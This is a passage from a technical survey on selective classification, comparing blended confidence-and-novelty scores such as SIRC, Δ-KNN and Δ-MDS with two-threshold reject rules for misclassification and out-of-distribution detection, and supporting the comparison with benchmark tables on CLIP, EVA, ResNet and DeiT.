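| DINOv3, ImageNet | Standard | 86.9% | 28.3 | 0.158 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Mixup | 87.0% | 29.9 | 0.174 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | CutMix | 87.1% | 27.9 | 0.160 |

On ResNet-18, mixup has almost the same NAURC as standard training, so its lower AURC comes from its higher accuracy. On DINOv3, a large vision transformer, mixup makes the ranking slightly worse. CutMix does the most harm on ResNet-18, but its AURC has a standard deviation of 7.1 over three runs, about as large as the difference from standard training. These figures are for MSP alone, so they do not show whether mixup makes a blended score lose more than it otherwise would.

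### When the norm no longer measures familiarity

A large L1 norm is supposed to show that the network has responded strongly to patterns it learned in training. Many transformers weaken this link by applying layer normalisation near the end. This step subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every activation beforehand leaves the result unchanged, so a stronger response no longer produces a larger norm.

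If the network scales its feature vector to length one, as CLIP does, the L1 norm still varies, but it then measures how evenly the response is spread over the activations. For a vector with L activations, it ranges from 1, when a single activation is nonzero, to √L, when all have the same size.

None of these studies compares results with and without the normalisation, but some of their results are relevant to its effect. When Heng and Soh added novel classes to EVA's test images, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances each averaged an AURC of 6.6, compared with 8.2 for MSP and 9.0 for SIRC with the norm. EVA's features therefore contain useful information about novelty that SIRC could not get from the norm.

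On DeiT-B, however, replacing the norm with the residual left the loss almost unchanged. The loss on ResNet-50 must also have another cause, because that network has no layer normalisation.

### Secondary scores that point the wrong way

Some secondary scores tend to be higher for ID errors than for correct predictions, which is the wrong direction for detecting those errors. The L1 norm behaves this way on Xia and Bouganis's DenseNet-121, yet adding it through SIRC barely changed the AUROC on ID errors. The wrong direction alone does little harm as long as softmax factors differ widely and few secondary scores are extreme.

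It matters much more when the softmax confidence barely varies. If SIRC ranks CLIP's predictions almost entirely by the norm, then an NAURC of 1.04 means that ranking by the norm is slightly worse than random at separating errors from correct predictions.

### Covariate shift

If blur or poor lighting lowers S₂ on an image that the network still classifies correctly, SIRC gives the correct prediction a lower score because the image looks unfamiliar. Heng and Soh tested the overall effect by mixing shifted images with ordinary ones. The table shows how much higher SIRC's NAURC is than MSP's.

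| Test images | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| With sketches | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| With corrupted images | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Shift increases the loss on ResNet-50, leaves it unchanged on EVA and reduces it on CLIP. Liang and colleagues used milder corruptions, and SIRC kept a small lead over MSP on all four of their networks. Covariate shift can therefore make a bad blend worse, but not always. To show that lower familiarity is the reason, a study would have to compare the secondary scores of shifted images that the network classifies correctly with those of ordinary ones.

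### Distances to correct and wrong predictions

The ordinary nearest-neighbour distance ignores whether the network classified each training image correctly. An ambiguous image may therefore get a low novelty score because it lies close to many training images, even if the network misclassified most of them. Heng and Soh account for this by storing the features of correctly and wrongly classified training images separately.

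For a new input, they find the k nearest vectors in each store. Let uᵢ be the distance to the i-th nearest correctly classified image and vᵢ the distance to the i-th nearest wrongly classified one. The score, Δ-KNN, is the average difference between the logarithms:

Δ-KNN = (1/k) Σᵢ (log vᵢ − log uᵢ)

Suppose an input's nearest correct neighbours are all at a distance of 0.4 and its nearest wrong ones at 0.8. Its score is log 2, or 0.69. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.69. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search would find vectors at 0.4 in both cases, so it would not distinguish the inputs.

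The logarithms come from a standard way of estimating density. In a space with d dimensions, the density around a point is roughly proportional to 1/rᵈ, where r is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so a closer neighbour means a denser region. The difference of the logarithms therefore estimates the log of the ratio between the density of correct predictions and that of wrong ones, apart from a constant and a positive factor that don't affect the ranking. The proof requires the stores and k to keep growing, whereas the experiments use k = 25.

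A second score, Δ-MDS, does the same with the Mahalanobis distance. It fits class means and a covariance matrix to the correctly classified training images, fits a separate set to the wrongly classified ones, and then compares the distances.

Heng and Soh add either score to the logit gap with a fixed weight. The table gives AURC times 100, which for the image models is averaged over the same test sets as before. The last column is for ordinary Amazon reviews.

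| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.43 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 12.2 |
| Logit gap | 5.67 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.83 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 20.6 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Δ-KNN + gap | 5.01 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Δ-MDS + gap | 5.12 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 12.2 |

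Separating correct from wrong predictions improves both distances on every model. Adding the gap improves them further, and the sums beat the gap alone. But most of the improvement over MSP comes from the gap. On CLIP, switching from MSP to the gap lowers AURC by 2.76, and adding Δ-KNN lowers it by another 0.66. On the reviews, where MSP is better than the gap, the best sum combines MSP with Δ-MDS and reaches 11.9.

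These results do not show that adding scores works better than SIRC's formula, because the winning sums also use different confidence and feature scores from the SIRC baseline, and no experiment changes only the combination rule. SIRC also cannot use the gap directly, because it needs a primary score with a maximum and the gap has none.

Δ-KNN may be weak on novel inputs because an input equally far from both stores scores zero, however large that distance is. The score still helped in the tests with novel classes. On CLIP, Δ-KNN averaged an AURC of 9.1, against 13.1 for the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance and 11.6 for MSP, and Δ-KNN with the gap reached 8.3.

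Both scores need labelled training images, including enough that the network gets wrong. For CLIP on plain ImageNet, Δ-MDS plus the gap had an AURC of 4.13 with all the labelled images and 10.5 with 1% of them. Δ-KNN plus the gap changed much less, from 3.98 to 4.58. With 0.1% of the images, its AURC was 4.81, almost the same as the 4.83 for the gap alone. Both scores are harder to use when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, because there are few mistakes to store, and those may not resemble the ones it makes on new images.

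### Checks with labelled ID data

Labelled ID images that the network did not train on are enough to detect losses like those on CLIP and ResNet-50 before deployment. The following checks need nothing else:

- Compute the AUROC of every score on ID errors. A secondary score near 50% carries no information about mistakes, and one below 50% points the wrong way. The logit gap belongs in this comparison too, since it may be a better confidence score than MSP.
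- Compare the spread of log(1 − MSP) with the spread of the logarithm of the novelty factor. If the first is not much larger, the secondary score will reorder many ordinary inputs. An almost constant MSP often means that the logits have the wrong scale.
- Count how many correct predictions have a secondary score below a. A share far above the 0.13% expected from a normal distribution means that SIRC will penalise many correct answers heavily.
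- Compute AURC and NAURC before and after blending, on the same images. An NAURC near 1 is a clear warning. The share of ID errors accepted at the intended threshold should accompany them, because AURC averages over thresholds that the system will never use.

A small difference in AURC could be due to chance. One way to check is to draw many random samples from the validation images, with replacement, and compute the change in AURC for each. Because both scores are evaluated on the same images each time, the variation in the change shows whether chance could explain the loss. Testing on blurred or darkened copies of the validation images, which keep their labels, shows how the blend copes with covariate shift. The practitioner should repeat all the checks after retraining the network.

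A blend that passes them may still miss novel inputs. Liang and colleagues found that, on EVA, SIRC matched MSP on ordinary images but did worse once they added novel classes. ID data also help little in choosing between harmless secondary scores. On Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50, the norm and the residual performed almost equally on ID errors, but the residual was far better on random noise and the norm was better on iNaturalist.

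## Is one blended score better than two separate thresholds?

Instead of blending the two scores, a system can give each its own threshold and accept a prediction only if

S₁ ≥ t₁ and S₂ ≥ t₂

With MSP as S₁ and a nearest-neighbour score as S₂, the classifier accepts an image only if the network is confident of its label and the image lies close enough to the training features. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this an "or" rule because one low score is enough for rejection. They distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably choose between known labels, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) draws the same distinction.

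### A rectangle instead of a curve

On a chart with S₁ on the horizontal axis and S₂ on the vertical axis, the two-threshold rule accepts every input in the rectangle to the right of t₁ and above t₂. SIRC instead uses a curved boundary, which leaves a narrowing strip on the right where an unfamiliar input can still pass if its softmax confidence is high enough.

The three invented inputs below show how the two rules differ. The two-threshold rule requires an MSP of at least 0.80 and an S₂ no more than three standard deviations below its ID mean. SIRC uses Xia and Bouganis's default a and b and a penalty limit of 0.200.

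| Input | MSP | S₂, in standard deviations from the ID mean | Two thresholds | SIRC penalty | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly fails both | 0.79 | −3.1 | Reject | 0.442 | Reject |
| Badly fails one | 0.995 | −6.0 | Reject | 0.105 | Accept |
| Passes both | 0.82 | −2.5 | Accept | 0.289 | Reject |

SIRC accepts the input with very unfamiliar features because its softmax confidence is close to 1. It rejects the input that passes both thresholds because moderate uncertainty and moderate novelty multiply into a large penalty. The two-threshold rule ignores how close an input comes to failing, so it treats an input that barely passes both thresholds the same as one that passes both easily.

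Both rules reject the input that narrowly fails both thresholds. This holds for any such input when the two rules accept the same share of correct predictions. If SIRC accepts an input, it also accepts every input with higher values of both scores. If it accepted an input that fails both thresholds, it would therefore accept everything the two-threshold rule accepts and more, and the shares would no longer match. The rules can disagree only about inputs that pass at least one threshold.

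Separate thresholds have the advantage of depending only on the ranking within each score. Squaring all the nearest-neighbour distances changes SIRC's ranking, but if the distance threshold is squared too, it accepts the same images as before. Poor calibration is also harmless if it preserves the order of the MSPs. On CLIP, where the softmax probably varied too little to outweigh the feature norm, a separate MSP threshold would still have worked as well as MSP does alone.

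However, two thresholds do not rank inputs. If a reviewer has time to check 50 predictions a day, a blended score identifies the 50 most doubtful, whereas two thresholds give only an unranked set of rejections. Standardising both scores and taking the smaller also gives a ranking, and changing the cutoff then moves both thresholds together and keeps the region rectangular.

### Neither shape is ideal

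Franc and colleagues proved that the best boundary is a straight line when the axes are r, the chance of an ID error, and g, the density of OOD inputs relative to ID inputs. Two separate thresholds accept a rectangle instead, which can include inputs that are fairly bad on both measures while excluding inputs with a lower total penalty. Suppose the total penalty is r + g and each threshold is 0.20. The rule accepts an input with r = 0.19 and g = 0.19, whose penalty is 0.38, but rejects one with r = 0.01 and g = 0.25, whose penalty is 0.26.

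This argument assumes the system has access to r and g. If it uses MSP and a crude feature score instead, a rectangle could still fit the data better than a line or SIRC's curve.

A straight line also allows two free choices, its slope and its position. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proposed choosing both on data that include OOD inputs. In its artificial example, with r and g known exactly, the system had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With a free slope, 13.3% of the accepted ID inputs were misclassified, compared with 14.3% for a fixed slope and 15.7% for g alone. No threshold on r alone could meet both limits.

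On real images the gain was much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 80% of ID images accepted, the error rate was 0.652% for MSP combined with the nearest-neighbour distance, 0.665% for the distance alone and 0.676% for MSP alone. The combination made about one fewer error per 7,700 accepted images than the distance alone. Franc and colleagues also chose the slope on the same images they used to measure the error rate.

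### How Li and colleagues score a pair of thresholds

Li and colleagues extended two common measures to pairs of thresholds, an approach they call double scoring (DS).

The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. Suppose a test has 100 ID images and 100 OOD images, and the system accepts 70 correctly classified ID images, 10 misclassified ID images and 20 OOD images. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.70. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

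Recall includes misclassified ID images in its denominator, so the classifier's accuracy limits F1. With an accuracy of 77.3%, even perfect rejection gives an F1 of only 0.87. F1 also falls as the number of OOD images grows, because more of them pass the same thresholds.

DS-AURC summarizes performance across all levels of coverage, the accepted share of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so at each level DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest share of failures among the accepted inputs. The metric is the area under the resulting curve.

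With two separate thresholds, switching to the best pair for a higher coverage level can reject inputs that the system accepted at a lower one. The best pair at 50% coverage might combine a strict MSP threshold with a loose novelty threshold, while the best pair at 60% does the reverse. An input could then pass at 50% and fail at 60%. With a blended score, loosening the threshold never rejects an input that the system already accepted.

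### What a second threshold added

Li and colleagues kept MSP as the confidence score and paired it with many novelty scores. The table gives AURC for MSP alone and DS-AURC for the pairs, both multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The classifiers were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B on ImageNet. Gram is a score based on correlations between a network's activations.

| Score added to MSP | ResNet-18, near | ResNet-18, far | DeiT-B, near | DeiT-B, far |
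|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Energy | 198.0 | 342.0 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| ViM | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |
| Gram | 201.1 | 313.1 | 240.9 | 97.4 |

With DeiT-B, adding a Mahalanobis threshold lowers the average share of failures among accepted images from 24.1% to 22.6% on near-OOD data and from 9.8% to 7.7% on far-OOD data. The best score to add depends on the network. With ResNet-18, Gram performs very poorly alone (AURC 548.6) but gives the largest gain on far-OOD images. It adds almost nothing with DeiT-B.

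DS-F1 changes much less. With DeiT-B, the Mahalanobis threshold raises it from 70.55% to 70.56% on near-OOD data and from 79.05% to 79.26% on far-OOD data. The second threshold therefore helps mainly at coverage levels other than the one with the highest F1. With DINOv3, a larger transformer, adding ReAct raises the best F1 more, from 75.4% to 76.8% on near-OOD data and from 84.4% to 85.3% on far-OOD data.

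On CIFAR-100, better training helped more with near-OOD images than a second threshold did. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, adds two kinds of mixed images and averages the network's weights during training. It lowered the near-OOD figure for MSP from 202.4 to 173.5, partly by raising accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. Adding a nearest-neighbour threshold to the SURE+ network left it at 173.5 but lowered the far-OOD figure from 314.0 to 252.9. The second threshold helped more than the training on DINOv3, where adding ReAct to the network with standard training lowered the near-OOD figure from 168.3 to 146.4, while SURE+ with MSP alone lowered it only to 156.0.

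### Why these measures cannot show a loss

A two-threshold rule becomes a one-threshold rule if one threshold is low enough for every input to pass. DS-F1 and DS-AURC search over all pairs of thresholds, including these, and pick the best on the test images. Li and colleagues prove that the result is never worse than using either score alone, so these metrics would show no harm even if the second score were random numbers.

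Luck probably explains little of the gain with DeiT-B, because the near-OOD test has about 100,000 images. Pairing MSP with itself lowers the near-OOD figure only from 241.44 to 241.35, so the method of calculation also explains little of it. The search gets a greater advantage from fitting the thresholds to the OOD images in the test, which a practitioner cannot do before deployment.

The guarantee does not cover comparisons with a blend. SIRC's region is curved rather than rectangular, so a pair of thresholds can do better or worse than SIRC. On DeiT-B, SIRC with MSP and the L1 norm scored 244.9 on near-OOD images, compared with 226.2 for MSP with a Mahalanobis threshold. But the two methods used different novelty scores, and Li and colleagues chose SIRC's settings on validation images and the threshold pairs on test images. If they had also chosen SIRC's a on the test images, SIRC could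 not have done worse than MSP alone either, because a low enough a removes the secondary score's influence.

Some of the published figures also conflict with the definition. The rule accepts an input only if both scores pass, so swapping their roles should change nothing. With ViM as the novelty score and MSP as the confidence score, the near-OOD DS-AURC on ResNet-18 is 198.4, but with the roles reversed it is 673.0. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ViM is a poor confidence score. But a correct threshold search could not produce the higher figure, because it could ignore ViM and get MSP's result. The search may have missed useful thresholds for scores with an unusual range.

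### Thresholds chosen on one kind of novelty and used on another

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data. They then tested the same thresholds on OOD data that they had not used to choose them, the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Rule | Validation, CIFAR-10 | Test on MNIST, same thresholds | Test on MNIST, thresholds tuned on the test set |
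|---|---|---|---|
| MSP threshold | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct threshold | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both thresholds | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Two thresholds kept their advantage on the new kind of novelty, but the best threshold values changed. With thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10, the pair beat the better single score by 1.1 points but fell 5.9 points short of the best pair for MNIST. A single ReAct threshold suited to MNIST, at 30.3%, would have beaten the pair chosen on CIFAR-10.

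The transferred thresholds were too strict. The best pair on the validation data required an MSP of at least 0.927, whereas the best pair on the test set required only 0.371. CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects and animals similar to those in CIFAR-100, so requiring high softmax confidence helps screen them out. Digits look very different, so ReAct can screen out more of them.

The kind of novelty may not be the only reason the best thresholds moved. F1 also depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images, so a different ratio would move them too. The experiment covers only one pair of scores and one change of OOD data, from near to far. Li and colleagues call threshold selection underexplored and suggest calibrating on synthetic images that imitate possible shifts.

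### Choosing thresholds from ID data

A target such as accepting 95% of correct predictions determines the threshold for a blended score, but many pairs of separate thresholds can meet the same target. For example, with 10,000 correct validation predictions, the target allows the system to reject 500. The novelty threshold could reject 100 and the softmax confidence threshold another 400, or the other way round.

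Labelled ID images are not enough to choose the two thresholds, just as they are not enough to choose SIRC's a and b. If S₂ is unrelated to correctness, tuning on them would assign all 500 rejections to MSP. OOD data would show whether a stricter novelty threshold does more good than harm, but only for the kinds of novelty in that data.

SIRC's default parameters are set by convention. A practitioner could also set two thresholds by convention, fixing t₂ at three standard deviations below the ID mean and then choosing t₁ so that 95% of correct predictions pass both. This would need no more data than SIRC. None of these experiments compares thresholds set this way with default SIRC on the same two scores.

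ID data can also support a formal guarantee. *Learn then Test* (2021) runs a statistical test on each pair of thresholds in a grid and keeps the pairs that meet two chosen limits with high confidence. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the system could reject at most 5% of ID images as OOD, and its list of possible labels could omit the true one for at most 1% of the ID images it accepted. Calibration used 8,000 ID images and no OOD images, and the resulting system identified over 99% of a set of shrunken ImageNet images as OOD.

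In that experiment, the threshold on the class scores controlled how many labels the system returned, not whether it abstained. *Learn then Test* also sets a single MSP threshold that limits the error rate among accepted predictions, so the same approach could probably set a pair of thresholds for abstention. The method's guarantees cover only ID inputs. The 99% detection rate was measured on one OOD set and could be much lower for classes close to the known ones.

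### Does a failed threshold explain the rejection?

Two thresholds record which score failed, whereas a blended score on its own gives only a total. Knowing why the system rejected an input can help people decide what to do next. For example, a person might choose between cat and dog for an ambiguous photograph, but a photograph of a fox may call for a new class.

Which threshold an input fails is an imperfect guide to why it was rejected. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that with a simple "or" rule, you can't identify the reason when an input fails both checks, and they suggest choosing the order of the checks carefully. Novel inputs also often fail only the softmax check. On Xia and Bouganis's 200-class ResNet-50, the MSP threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions rejects about 59% of OOD images. Labeling every input that fails on MSP "ambiguous" would therefore mislabel many novel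 images.

A system that uses a blended score can log the score's components too. If SIRC rejects an input with an MSP of 0.98 and a novelty factor of 21, a reviewer can tell from the log that unfamiliar features caused the rejection, because the input would have passed on MSP alone.
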